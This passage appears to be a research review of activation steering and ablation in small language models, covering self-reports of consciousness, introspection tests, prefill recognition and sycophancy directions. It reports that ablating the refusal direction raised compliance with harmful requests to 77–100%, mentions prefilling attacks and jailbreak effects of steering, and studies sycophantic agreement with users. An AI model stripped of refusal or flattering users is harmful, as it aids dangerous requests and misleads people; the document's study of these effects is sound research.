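In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three small chat models to rate from 0 to 10 whether they were conscious, sentient, agents and persons, and whether they had souls. They asked similar questions about the minds of animals, machines, natural objects and humans. In a separate condition, they added a "consciousness vector", the difference between the models' mean activations on examples that affirm a model's consciousness and on examples that deny it.

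The models' average rating of themselves rose from 2.17 before any edit to 4.77 after ablation and 7.04 with the vector added. Each cell in the table gives its ratings in the same order.

| Rating (0–10) | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own consciousness | 5.34 → 6.29 → 7.61 | 1.88 → 7.56 → 7.28 | 0.00 → 0.15 → 5.98 |
| Own agency | 4.92 → 6.30 → 7.21 | 2.91 → 7.83 → 7.75 | 0.05 → 3.37 → 5.74 |
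| Minds of machines | 4.84 → 5.78 → 7.14 | 0.82 → 3.81 → 7.14 | 0.01 → 1.25 → 6.02 |
| Minds of natural objects | 5.73 → 6.52 → 7.32 | 0.76 → 4.66 → 7.36 | 0.41 → 1.61 → 6.33 |
| Minds of humans | 6.91 → 7.27 → 7.58 | 6.64 → 7.96 → 6.79 | 7.72 → 7.77 → 6.84 |

Gemma 2 2B accounts for about three-quarters of the average rise after ablation. In Gemma 2 9B, the rating for consciousness barely changed, although the edit removed harm refusal. Across the three models, compliance with harmful requests rose from 2–8% to 77–100%. Gemma 2 9B's denial of consciousness evidently does not depend on the harm refusal direction, though its denial of agency partly does. Joad and colleagues found that many refusals unrelated to safety survive this ablation, which supports this interpretation.

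Adding the consciousness vector changed what all three models claimed about themselves. It also raised their average rating of machine minds from 1.88 to 6.82, while their average rating of human minds rose only from 7.00 to 7.11. A sample of 500 Americans rated machines at 1.86, so steering moved the models' ratings of machines much further from people's.

Kim and colleagues base their claim that the edits restore human beliefs mainly on 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Both edits brought the models' answers closer to the public's. The paper's example questions, such as whether there is life after death, are ones people tend to answer positively, so a general shift toward positive answers would produce some of the same improvement.

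The vector's larger effect is also less informative than it looks, because Kim and colleagues chose its strength partly by how much it raised the models' claims about themselves. Some of the denying examples they used to estimate the vector identify the speaker as a language model, so it probably contains some AI self-identification. Ablating the vector would come closer to the missing experiment than adding it does.

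General damage doesn't fully explain the ablation results. Ablation didn't change scores on a test of general knowledge or significantly affect tests of reasoning about what other people believe. In a related paper, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found that self-ratings rose whether or not the models reasoned before answering.

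They also compared directions in Llama 3 8B before and after post-training. The cosine similarity between the safety and consciousness directions went from −0.07 to −0.17, which they interpret as post-training teaching the model to treat claims of consciousness as unsafe. The shift was consistent across layers but small, since at a cosine of −0.17 one direction accounts for only about 3% of the other's squared length. The safety direction in this comparison came from refusing and complying replies, whereas the one they ablated came from harmful and harmless requests.

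A similar shift occurred for attributing minds to other things, and a control suggests that the subject matter did not cause it. The shift disappeared when the researchers replaced questions about a robot's consciousness with questions about its durability. But this control measured angles between directions, not the models' ratings. Asking the ablated models to rate a robot's durability would show whether they had begun to rate everything higher.

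### Self-reports that researchers can check

Some claims a model makes about itself can be checked. In concept injection, researchers add the vector for a concept such as bread to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. They know which trials included an injection, so they can count correct detections and false alarms.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used this method on Gemma 3 27B. The unedited model detected 10.8% of injections and raised no false alarms. After the researchers ablated the refusal direction, it detected 63.8% but raised false alarms in 7.3% of trials without an injection. The share of injections that it both detected and named correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. The researchers found similar results in four other models. They argue that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which suppresses accurate reports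 along with inaccurate ones.

A lower threshold for reporting could explain the result, but a tendency to say yes could not by itself, since it would raise false alarms about as much as detections. Suppose injections produce an internal signal between 2 and 8, ordinary trials produce one between 0 and 3, and the model reports an injection only when the signal is above 7. If the threshold dropped to 2.5, the model would report most injections and raise a few false alarms, without becoming any more sensitive to injections.

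Ablation did not remove the features behind the denials, which are in later layers and push the model toward "no" unless an injection switches them off. A single added vector, trained to improve detection, raised the detection rate by about 75 percentage points on unfamiliar concepts with no false alarms, so refusal is not the only thing suppressing the reports. The edited model also lost coherence under stronger injections, so the main comparison uses a weak one.

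The same edit made another kind of self-report worse. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, used prefilling to make ten models produce harmful replies, and then asked whether the model had meant to say that. The models claimed 25.3% of these replies as intended. The researchers measured recognition as the difference in claim rates between natural and prefilled replies:

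Δ = P(claim | natural reply) − P(claim | prefilled reply)

The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 74 points. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from the weights of six models, the gap fell to nearly zero.

When the models disowned a reply, they mostly cited safety or their refusal rules. They seem to have recognized the text as foreign because they would refuse to write it. A model without harm refusal would write such text unprompted, so it has no similar reason to disown it. This may explain why removing harm refusal reduced recognition. Removing a random direction also reduced recognition in most cases, so part of the loss may come from disturbing the model.

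Refusal training thus appears both to block reports of injected concepts and to provide the evidence models use to recognize prefilled text. Consistent with this, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that several narrow circuits, each supporting one kind of self-report, may explain such results better than a general ability to introspect.

### Reading a changed self-report

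If an edited model starts to claim feelings, the edit may have brought back a self-report that post-training had suppressed. It may instead have switched the model to a different character, who claims feelings as the narrator of a novel would. Or it may have damaged the model, so that it agrees more readily or gives everything higher ratings.

There is no more reason to believe the edited model's answer about its feelings than the original model's. Training a model to deny feelings would make it deny them whether or not it had any, and training it on human text would likewise make it claim them, because people often write about their feelings. Removing the effect of one kind of training leaves the effect of the other. The competing interpretations still predict different results in tests that do not require knowing whether the model has experiences.

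| Test | Released report | Different character | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inject a concept and ask about it | Detections rise much more than false alarms | Little improvement | Both rise |
| Ask for a name, birthplace and job | The model still says it is an AI | It invents a biography | Answers vary between attempts |
| Cap the Assistant Axis during the edit | Claims of feeling remain | Claims mostly disappear | Claims probably remain |
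| Edit a random direction by the same amount | Few new claims | Few new claims | Similar new claims |
| Reverse the question, or ask about unrelated qualities | Answers stay consistent | Answers mostly stay consistent | The model agrees with both versions |

Lu and colleagues' steering results are the clearest case of steering producing a different character. The steered Qwen falsely claimed to have been born in São Paulo, so it was not revealing something that training had hidden. The concept injection results are the best evidence that steering can release a report that training had suppressed, but those experiments tested reports of a disturbance that researchers introduced, not reports of feelings. Kim and colleagues' ratings are compatible with all three readings. The rise in supernatural belief they also found would fit a more human character, and the high ratings for machines would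 fit a general upward shift in ratings.

A random edit can change behavior if it is as large as the edit being tested. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used role vectors to steer against sycophancy and found that random vectors of the same size also reduced sycophancy in Qwen 3 32B.

Researchers should also compare what a model says about itself with what it does. In the betting task in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, both abliterated models used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticize their own decisions, but were no less likely than before to make the same decision when the task was repeated. A change in how a model describes its uncertainty therefore need not mean a change in how firmly it decides. The same study found that one downloaded abliterated model came with an outdated template that garbled its system prompt, and reran that part of the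 experiment with the correct template. This error is especially likely to affect self-identification, because system prompts often tell the model what it is.

A direct experiment could ablate a narrower direction, computed from the model replies in Lu and colleagues' work as the difference between playing a role fully and playing it while still identifying as an AI. Researchers would then ask the model what it is in many wordings, with and without a role, and measure its tone, its refusals of harmful requests and its answers about its own experience. If the model stopped identifying as an AI and these other behaviors stayed the same, self-identification would have its own narrow direction. If it also became theatrical or helped with dangerous requests, the edit would have removed part of the broader assistant persona.

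## Sycophancy directions and their removal

Removing sycophancy should improve a model, whereas removing harm refusal or abstention can make it less safe or less accurate. But users are often right, so an edit that weakens agreement in general would also make the model reject true statements. A test in which every user is mistaken would not detect this problem.

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several behaviors, and a direction for one may not control another.

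| Form | Example | Better behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Caving to pushback | The model gives a correct answer, then drops it when the user objects | Keep the answer unless the user gives a good reason to change it |
| Endorsing a false belief | The user thinks 18 − 12 is 5, and the model agrees | Correct the user |
| Echoing an opinion | The model tells one user that cats are better than dogs and another the reverse | Hold one view, or none |
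| Praise | The model calls an ordinary question brilliant | Answer without flattery |

Caving to pushback is tricky to fix because changing an answer is sometimes right. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) challenged Gemma 3 4B's answers to TruthfulQA questions. The model abandoned a correct answer in 21% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 11%. An edit that made it ignore objections would prevent both kinds of change.

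The effect of the objection's wording also matters and varies by model. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 49.7% of the time when the user only expressed doubt and 37.7% of the time when the user claimed to be upset. Llama 3.2 1B switched 37.8% of the time when the user only expressed doubt and 52.4% of the time when the user claimed to be upset.

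### Estimating the direction

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli et al., 2023) introduced the standard method for finding a sycophancy direction. The method subtracts the model's mean activation on truthful answers from its mean activation on sycophantic ones, using pairs of answers to the same question.

Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so the question's subject cancels out. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a version that also ends both answers with the same token, so that the vector does not merely reflect the last word.

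Rimsky and colleagues built their sycophancy vector from 1,000 pairs and checked its effect on TruthfulQA. Subtracting the vector raised the scores of two Llama 2 chat models by only 0.01 and 0.02, while adding it lowered them by 0.05 and 0.03.

If the user is wrong in every pair, the sycophantic answer always agrees and the truthful one always disagrees, so the vector also contains agreement in general. In a toy activation, let the first number represent agreeing and the second represent deferring to the user against the model's own knowledge. Sycophantic agreement is (4, 4), a correction is (0, 0), and agreement with a true statement is (4, 0). The direction is the difference between the first two, (4, 4), scaled to length 1. Ablating it turns sycophantic agreement into (0, 0), as intended, but also turns correct agreement into (2, −2), which halves the signal for agreeing.

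### One direction or several

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) estimated separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. Agreement is sycophantic if the model repeats a user's false claim, and genuine if the claim is true. The researchers used arithmetic problems and simple facts, such as which country a city is in. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user made no claim, so ignorance could not explain why it agreed with a false claim. To study praise, they added flattering phrases to replies.

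In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the directions partly realigned after layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with a cosine similarity below 0.2 at every layer. The early layers apparently represent agreement without distinguishing true claims from false ones, so an edit there would probably weaken correct agreement as well.

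The researchers then steered along each direction and measured how all three behaviors changed. The table gives the average change across layers in percentage points, first for the targeted behavior, then for the other behavior that changed most.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
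| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

These results show that the behaviors can change separately, but they are weak evidence about whether steering can make a sycophantic model less sycophantic. The unedited models almost never endorsed a false claim on such easy questions, so the researchers steered them toward sycophantic agreement and praise. This made the models more sycophantic without changing how they responded to true claims.

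On a harder test, Qwen3-30B endorsed misinformation in 49.8% of its replies before any edit. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed this behavior 4.5 times as much as any other. When the user kept pressing a false belief, adding the sycophantic direction made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier, while the genuine direction had almost no effect. But the two directions raised the number of times the model reversed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

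Vennemeyer and colleagues also applied directional ablation to each behavior, removing several directions from the activations at once. A linear score could then no longer detect that behavior, but it could still detect the others in the later layers. This result does not show how the edited model would reply.

Sycophantic agreement may involve more than one direction. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared two forms of it, accepting a false fact and adopting a user's opinion. In each conversation, the assistant first corrected the user or stayed neutral, and the user then objected. The researchers estimated one direction for each form and tested both directions on both forms.

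| Measure | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Probe trained on facts: tested on facts / opinions (AUROC) | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| Probe trained on opinions: tested on opinions / facts (AUROC) | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |

Gemma appears to use nearly the same direction for opinion and factual sycophancy, but Llama does not. In Llama, the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by up to 59 percentage points, while the factual direction changed it by only 19.

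Factual and opinion sycophancy share a direction in Gemma, but this did not make them easier to remove. Steering with either vector gave sycophancy rates between 63% and 82%, so the model still gave in to most users even at the lowest rate. In Llama, a single vector estimated from both forms cut factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% without too many unclear replies. Applying two separate vectors, each at its own strength, cut them to 9% and 7%. Some of that gain may come from searching more combinations of settings, because the lowest of many results tends to be lower by chance.

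### Attention heads and pushback

The residual stream may be the wrong place to look for a model's tendency to give in when a user objects. Genadi and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream, the feed-forward networks and individual attention heads in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. A probe on Gemma's residual stream distinguished sycophantic replies from firm ones with 99.6% accuracy. The researchers then steered each part against its probe's direction. The table shows how often a correct first answer became wrong after the user objected.

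| Edit | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction in feed-forward networks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in selected heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Steering a few heads in the middle layers worked best in both models. Steering the residual stream did no better than a random edit to the heads in Llama and had no real effect in Gemma. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, about a fifth of TruthfulQA. If the test set was that size, Llama abandoned 44 of 85 correct answers before the edit and 21 of 84 after it, a large change. Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 before and 31 of 90 after, a difference that could easily be chance.

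The gains were smaller on other question sets. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the edit lowered the rate from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama. The system prompt alone reached 58.3% in Llama.

The selected heads pay most attention to the user's objection and to the model's own apology, so steering them may stop the model from giving those words too much weight. They are not simply the heads that track truth. Steering along an existing truthfulness direction made Gemma's answers more accurate before and after the objection but hardly changed how often the model gave in. The truthfulness and sycophancy directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 across the heads.

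### Vectors that were not built for sycophancy

Kelkar and colleagues tested whether a researcher needs sycophancy data at all. They took ready-made vectors for the Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate roles, each the difference between a model's activations while playing the role and as its usual self. They compared these with a vector built by the standard method from about 2,000 question pairs. The test used philosophy questions with two possible answers, one of which matched the user's stated opinion. The main measure was a score:

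s = log p(answer matching the user) − log p(other answer)

A positive score means the model leans toward the user. The table shows how steering changed the score and, in percentage points, the share of questions on which the model sided with the user. Before any edit, that share was 59.7% in Gemma 2 27B and 84% in Qwen 3 32B.

| Vector | Gemma: score | Gemma: share | Qwen: score | Qwen: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
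| Built for sycophancy | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, average of ten | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three roles changed the score 68% as much as the targeted vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. Their directions differ greatly from the targeted vector, with no cosine similarity above 0.17 in absolute value. Joad and colleagues found the same pattern in refusal. Many directions can apparently make a model less inclined to agree, so lowering a sycophancy score does not show that a researcher has found where the model stores sycophancy.

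The random vectors also make the Qwen result harder to interpret. At the strength used for the targeted vector, they lowered Qwen's score by 1.10 on average, more than half of the targeted vector's reduction of 1.97.

All four chosen vectors brought Gemma's share down to about 50%, but that doesn't show that Gemma stopped following the user's opinion. A model that ignored the opinion would score 50%, but so would one that always chose option A, because each question appeared with its answers in both orders. The unedited Gemma already had a 93% bias toward option A.

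Role names are also an unreliable guide to how the vectors affect sycophancy. The Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy in Gemma when added, but in Qwen only when subtracted. Kelkar and colleagues left both vectors out of the averages. Roles such as Peacekeeper and Collaborator did not reliably increase sycophancy.

### A reduction in all 30 configurations

Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) studied deference to authority in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*. They gave five 8-billion-parameter models multiple-choice questions in which one or two invented experts endorsed a wrong answer. Each of the 285 questions appeared three times, once for each wrong answer. They tested each model with six prompt arrangements, for a total of 30 configurations.

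Post-training increased the models' deference to experts. When two experts endorsed the wrong answer, the pretrained-only Llama 3.0 8B chose it 61% to 62% of the time, compared with 91% to 96% for the chat version. The models responded more to the expert's claim than to the expert's credentials. Placing the claim after the question instead of before it raised deference by 2.6 to 9.9 points.

The researchers built a steering vector by identifying the five tokens that contributed most to each sycophantic answer, replacing them with blanks, and averaging the resulting change in activations. Steering with this vector reduced deference in all 30 configurations, from 96.1% to 25.1% in the best case.

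The best result for four of the five models was between 24.3% and 25.3%, which is also the rate for guessing. If a model ignores the expert, a wrong reply matches exactly one of the three wrong claims, so the rate is:

deference = (1 − accuracy) / 3

A model that guessed among the four options would be right 25% of the time and match the expert's wrong claim 25% of the time. A model that ignored the expert and answered 70% of the questions correctly would match the claim 10% of the time, if its errors were spread evenly. The steered models may therefore have lost the ability to choose sensibly, or they may have answered better while still deferring sometimes. The main results do not distinguish these possibilities because they count only how often the models matched the expert's claim.

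The published formula makes the first possibility more plausible. It defines the vector as the original activation minus the blanked one, which should represent the influence of the expert's claim. It then adds a positive multiple of this vector, which should strengthen deference. Either the formula has the wrong sign or adding the vector disrupted the models' choices. The researchers also chose the steering settings using 72 of the 855 prompts in their reported results, so the reductions may be somewhat overstated.

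Mild steering with the standard method gave a much weaker result. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction from 100 pairs of answers in each of four models and tested it on questions where a stored memory of the user's beliefs could mislead the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, with a filter that screened the memories, subtracting the direction lowered the sycophancy rate from 35.8% to 31.3%, but the change was not statistically significant for any of the three AI judges. None of their 600 comparisons of steering against the direction with no steering showed a significant reduction.

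Adding the direction significantly increased agreement with false beliefs under all three judges in two of the models. Together with Rimsky and colleagues' TruthfulQA scores, this suggests that making a model more sycophantic is easier than making it less so. Sharma and colleagues note that they did not test a random direction or agreement with true statements, so even the small reduction in Llama could come from a general tendency to disagree.

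### Disagreeing with everyone

Suppose 100 users each state a false claim, another 100 each state a true one, and the unedited model agrees with 60 of the false claims and 95 of the true ones.

| Model | Agrees with false claims | Agrees with true claims | Correct replies (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 60 | 95 | 135 |
| Edit that weakens all agreement | 10 | 45 | 135 |
| Edit that weakens only sycophancy | 10 | 94 | 184 |
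| Model that always disagrees | 0 | 0 | 100 |

On a test that includes only mistaken users, both edits reduce the number of false claims the model accepts from 60 to 10, and a model that always disagrees gets a perfect score. But the edit that weakens all agreement does not improve accuracy, because it makes the model correct 50 more false claims and also reject 50 more true ones.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, proposes a test that includes both sides of every topic. He told Llama 3 8B Instruct in one conversation that the Earth is flat and in another that it is round, and asked each time whether it agreed. The test covered 25 topics, including matters of taste, where agreeing with both sides is the sign of sycophancy. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but usually rejected the opposite claim. A one-sided test would have counted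 this stable preference as sycophancy.

Buchan estimated a direction by subtracting the average activation before the model agreed from the average before it disagreed, then added it to the model's activations. In relative terms, agreement on sycophantic topics fell by 89% from a baseline of 93%. Agreement with established facts fell by 14% from a baseline of 96%, or by 20% when averaged over all the correct factual statements. The model became less willing to affirm that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real. Adding the direction therefore reduced agreement in general, but it reduced sycophantic agreement much more.

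In a sweep of steering strengths, the same edit left the model agreeing with only 9% of the statements on the sycophantic topics. It must have rejected both sides in most cases, such as the claims that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Rejecting both is less sycophantic than agreeing with both, but it does not give the user a consistent view.

The edit did more damage where there was little sycophancy to remove. Buchan mainly prompted the model to act as a friend having a casual chat. With a neutral prompt, the model agreed with only 5% of the statements on the sycophantic topics even before steering. Steering at half strength then cut its agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3% under the casual prompt. A permanent anti-sycophancy edit would act on every prompt, so it would also affect the model's ordinary answers.

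Buchan found that sycophantic and factual agreement occupy largely different parts of activation space at layer 8, where he applied the edit. Yet his direction overlapped about equally with both. This is to be expected, since he estimated it by contrasting agreement with disagreement, whether or not the agreement was correct. Editing an early layer may also have contributed, because Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement separate only in later layers. But the edit was also nonspecific at layer 16 and had almost no effect at layer 24.

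Some evidence suggests that steering against sycophancy can also affect harm refusal. Buchan cites a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, who found that steering with vectors for apparently harmless traits, including sycophancy, changed how often jailbreaks succeeded. The size of the change depended on the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction.

Kelkar and colleagues ran a smaller test for excessive disagreement on Qwen 3 32B, using eight true and eight false claims. With either the Skeptic or the Judge vector, the model gave the correct fact for all 16, so they found no overcorrection. The test was easy, since the unedited model also got all 16 right. The grader was an AI that could see which vector produced each reply, and more than two-thirds of the saved replies it read had reached a 500-character limit.

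Buchan's results come from one small model stored in a 4-bit format. In Mistral 7B, the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of side effects.

### A protocol for testing a capitulation direction

Before trying to edit a direction for caving to pushback, Aamir and Bin Adil tested whether a usable one exists. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions, objected to each answer in four scripted ways and recorded the second answer. An AI judge decided whether the model had switched to a wrong answer, kept its answer or dropped it without choosing another. Searching the reply for the correct answer would have underestimated the rate of switching by 18 points in Qwen and 24 in Llama, because a model that gives up the right answer often mentions it while apologizing.

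The researchers considered only questions that the model had first answered correctly, and excluded replies that withdrew an answer without giving another. They saved each layer's activation at the last token before the second reply. The activation at this position shows whether the model was about to give in, before it had written any apology.

The model gives up its answers more easily on some questions than on others, so comparing all the switched answers with all the kept ones could produce a direction that reflects the subject of the questions rather than sycophancy. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore compared answers to the same question. For each question on which the model gave in to some objections and resisted others, they subtracted the average activation before it kept its answer from the average before it switched. They then averaged these differences across questions, 48 for Qwen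 and 40 for Llama.

Next, they left out one question at a time, estimated the direction from the rest and used it to score the omitted question. Leaving out one conversation at a time would not be enough, because four conversations about the same question share most of their text.

Like Frank, they repeated the procedure with shuffled labels. They did this 20 times and shuffled the labels within each question. They also tested the method on whether the prompt contained an objection, a distinction they knew the model must encode. If the method failed there, they could not conclude anything from a failure on capitulation.

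Finally, they decided in advance that the direction had to reach an AUROC of at least 0.70 on unseen questions and exceed the average for shuffled labels by more than two standard deviations. They would ablate the direction only if it met both criteria, and they planned to test the ablation on a separate half of the questions.

| Measure (AUROC) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on the questions used to estimate it | 0.623 | 0.708 |
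| Tested on unseen questions, best layer | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Level that shuffled labels rarely exceed | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Whether an objection is present, unseen questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both models failed. The usual check, which scores a direction on the data used to estimate it, can be misleading. In an early trial with only 13 questions, the direction in Qwen scored 0.814 on that data but 0.53 on unseen questions, barely better than guessing.

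The protocol guards well against false discoveries but could miss a real direction. The method's perfect score at detecting objections does not show that it could find a subtler signal, because objections are very easy to detect. A direction can also control a behavior without predicting it. If every objection pushed the activations equally far along some direction, that direction would not separate the answers a model kept from those it switched, but ablating it might still stop the switching. Aamir and Bin Adil did not ablate anything, because neither direction passed.

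Their result is easier to reconcile with the near-perfect probes in other studies if we consider where each study read the activations. Baez and colleagues read them at the end of the second reply, when the model had already apologized or held its position. A probe there can recognize sycophantic text without being able to predict it. Genadi and colleagues' examples also include the second reply, so their 99.6% may partly reflect the same thing. Buchan read activations before the reply and predicted agreement on unfamiliar topics with an AUROC of 0.81, though in a larger model and mostly for other kinds of sycophancy.

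### Where a removable direction is most likely

Praise is the behavior most likely to have its own direction, because its direction is nearly perpendicular to those for both kinds of agreement at every layer. But Vennemeyer and colleagues estimated that direction from replies to which they had added the praise, and they tested it only by making models flatter users more. Nobody in these studies tried to stop a model that flatters its users from doing so.

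Echoing opinions responds most strongly to steering, including the 59-point change in Llama 3.1 8B and the near-collapse of agreement in Buchan's test. But because opinions have no correct answer, this is also where it is hardest to tell whether steering has simply made the model more disagreeable. Endorsing false beliefs allows a clearer test, since the steered model should still endorse true ones, and the one experiment that tested both found damage. The evidence for a direction in the residual stream is weakest for caving to pushback. The best reduction came from a few attention heads in Llama 3.2 3B, and the two smallest models had no usable direction.

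Model size alone does not explain the differences between models. Gemma 3 12B seems to have a single direction for both accepting false facts and adopting the user's opinions, but steering along it left most of the sycophancy in place. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B has a separate direction for each, and steering along them reduced both forms of sycophancy to below 10%.

Results may depend as much on the measure as on the model. The most consistent reductions come from multiple-choice questions, where a model that no longer chooses sensibly can look less sycophantic. Stronger evidence would come from written replies to both correct and mistaken users, with accuracy reported alongside agreement and a comparison with a push of the same size in a random direction. None of these studies measured replies after plain directional ablation of a sycophancy direction, so it is unknown how much sycophancy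 would remain, even in Llama 3.1 8B.
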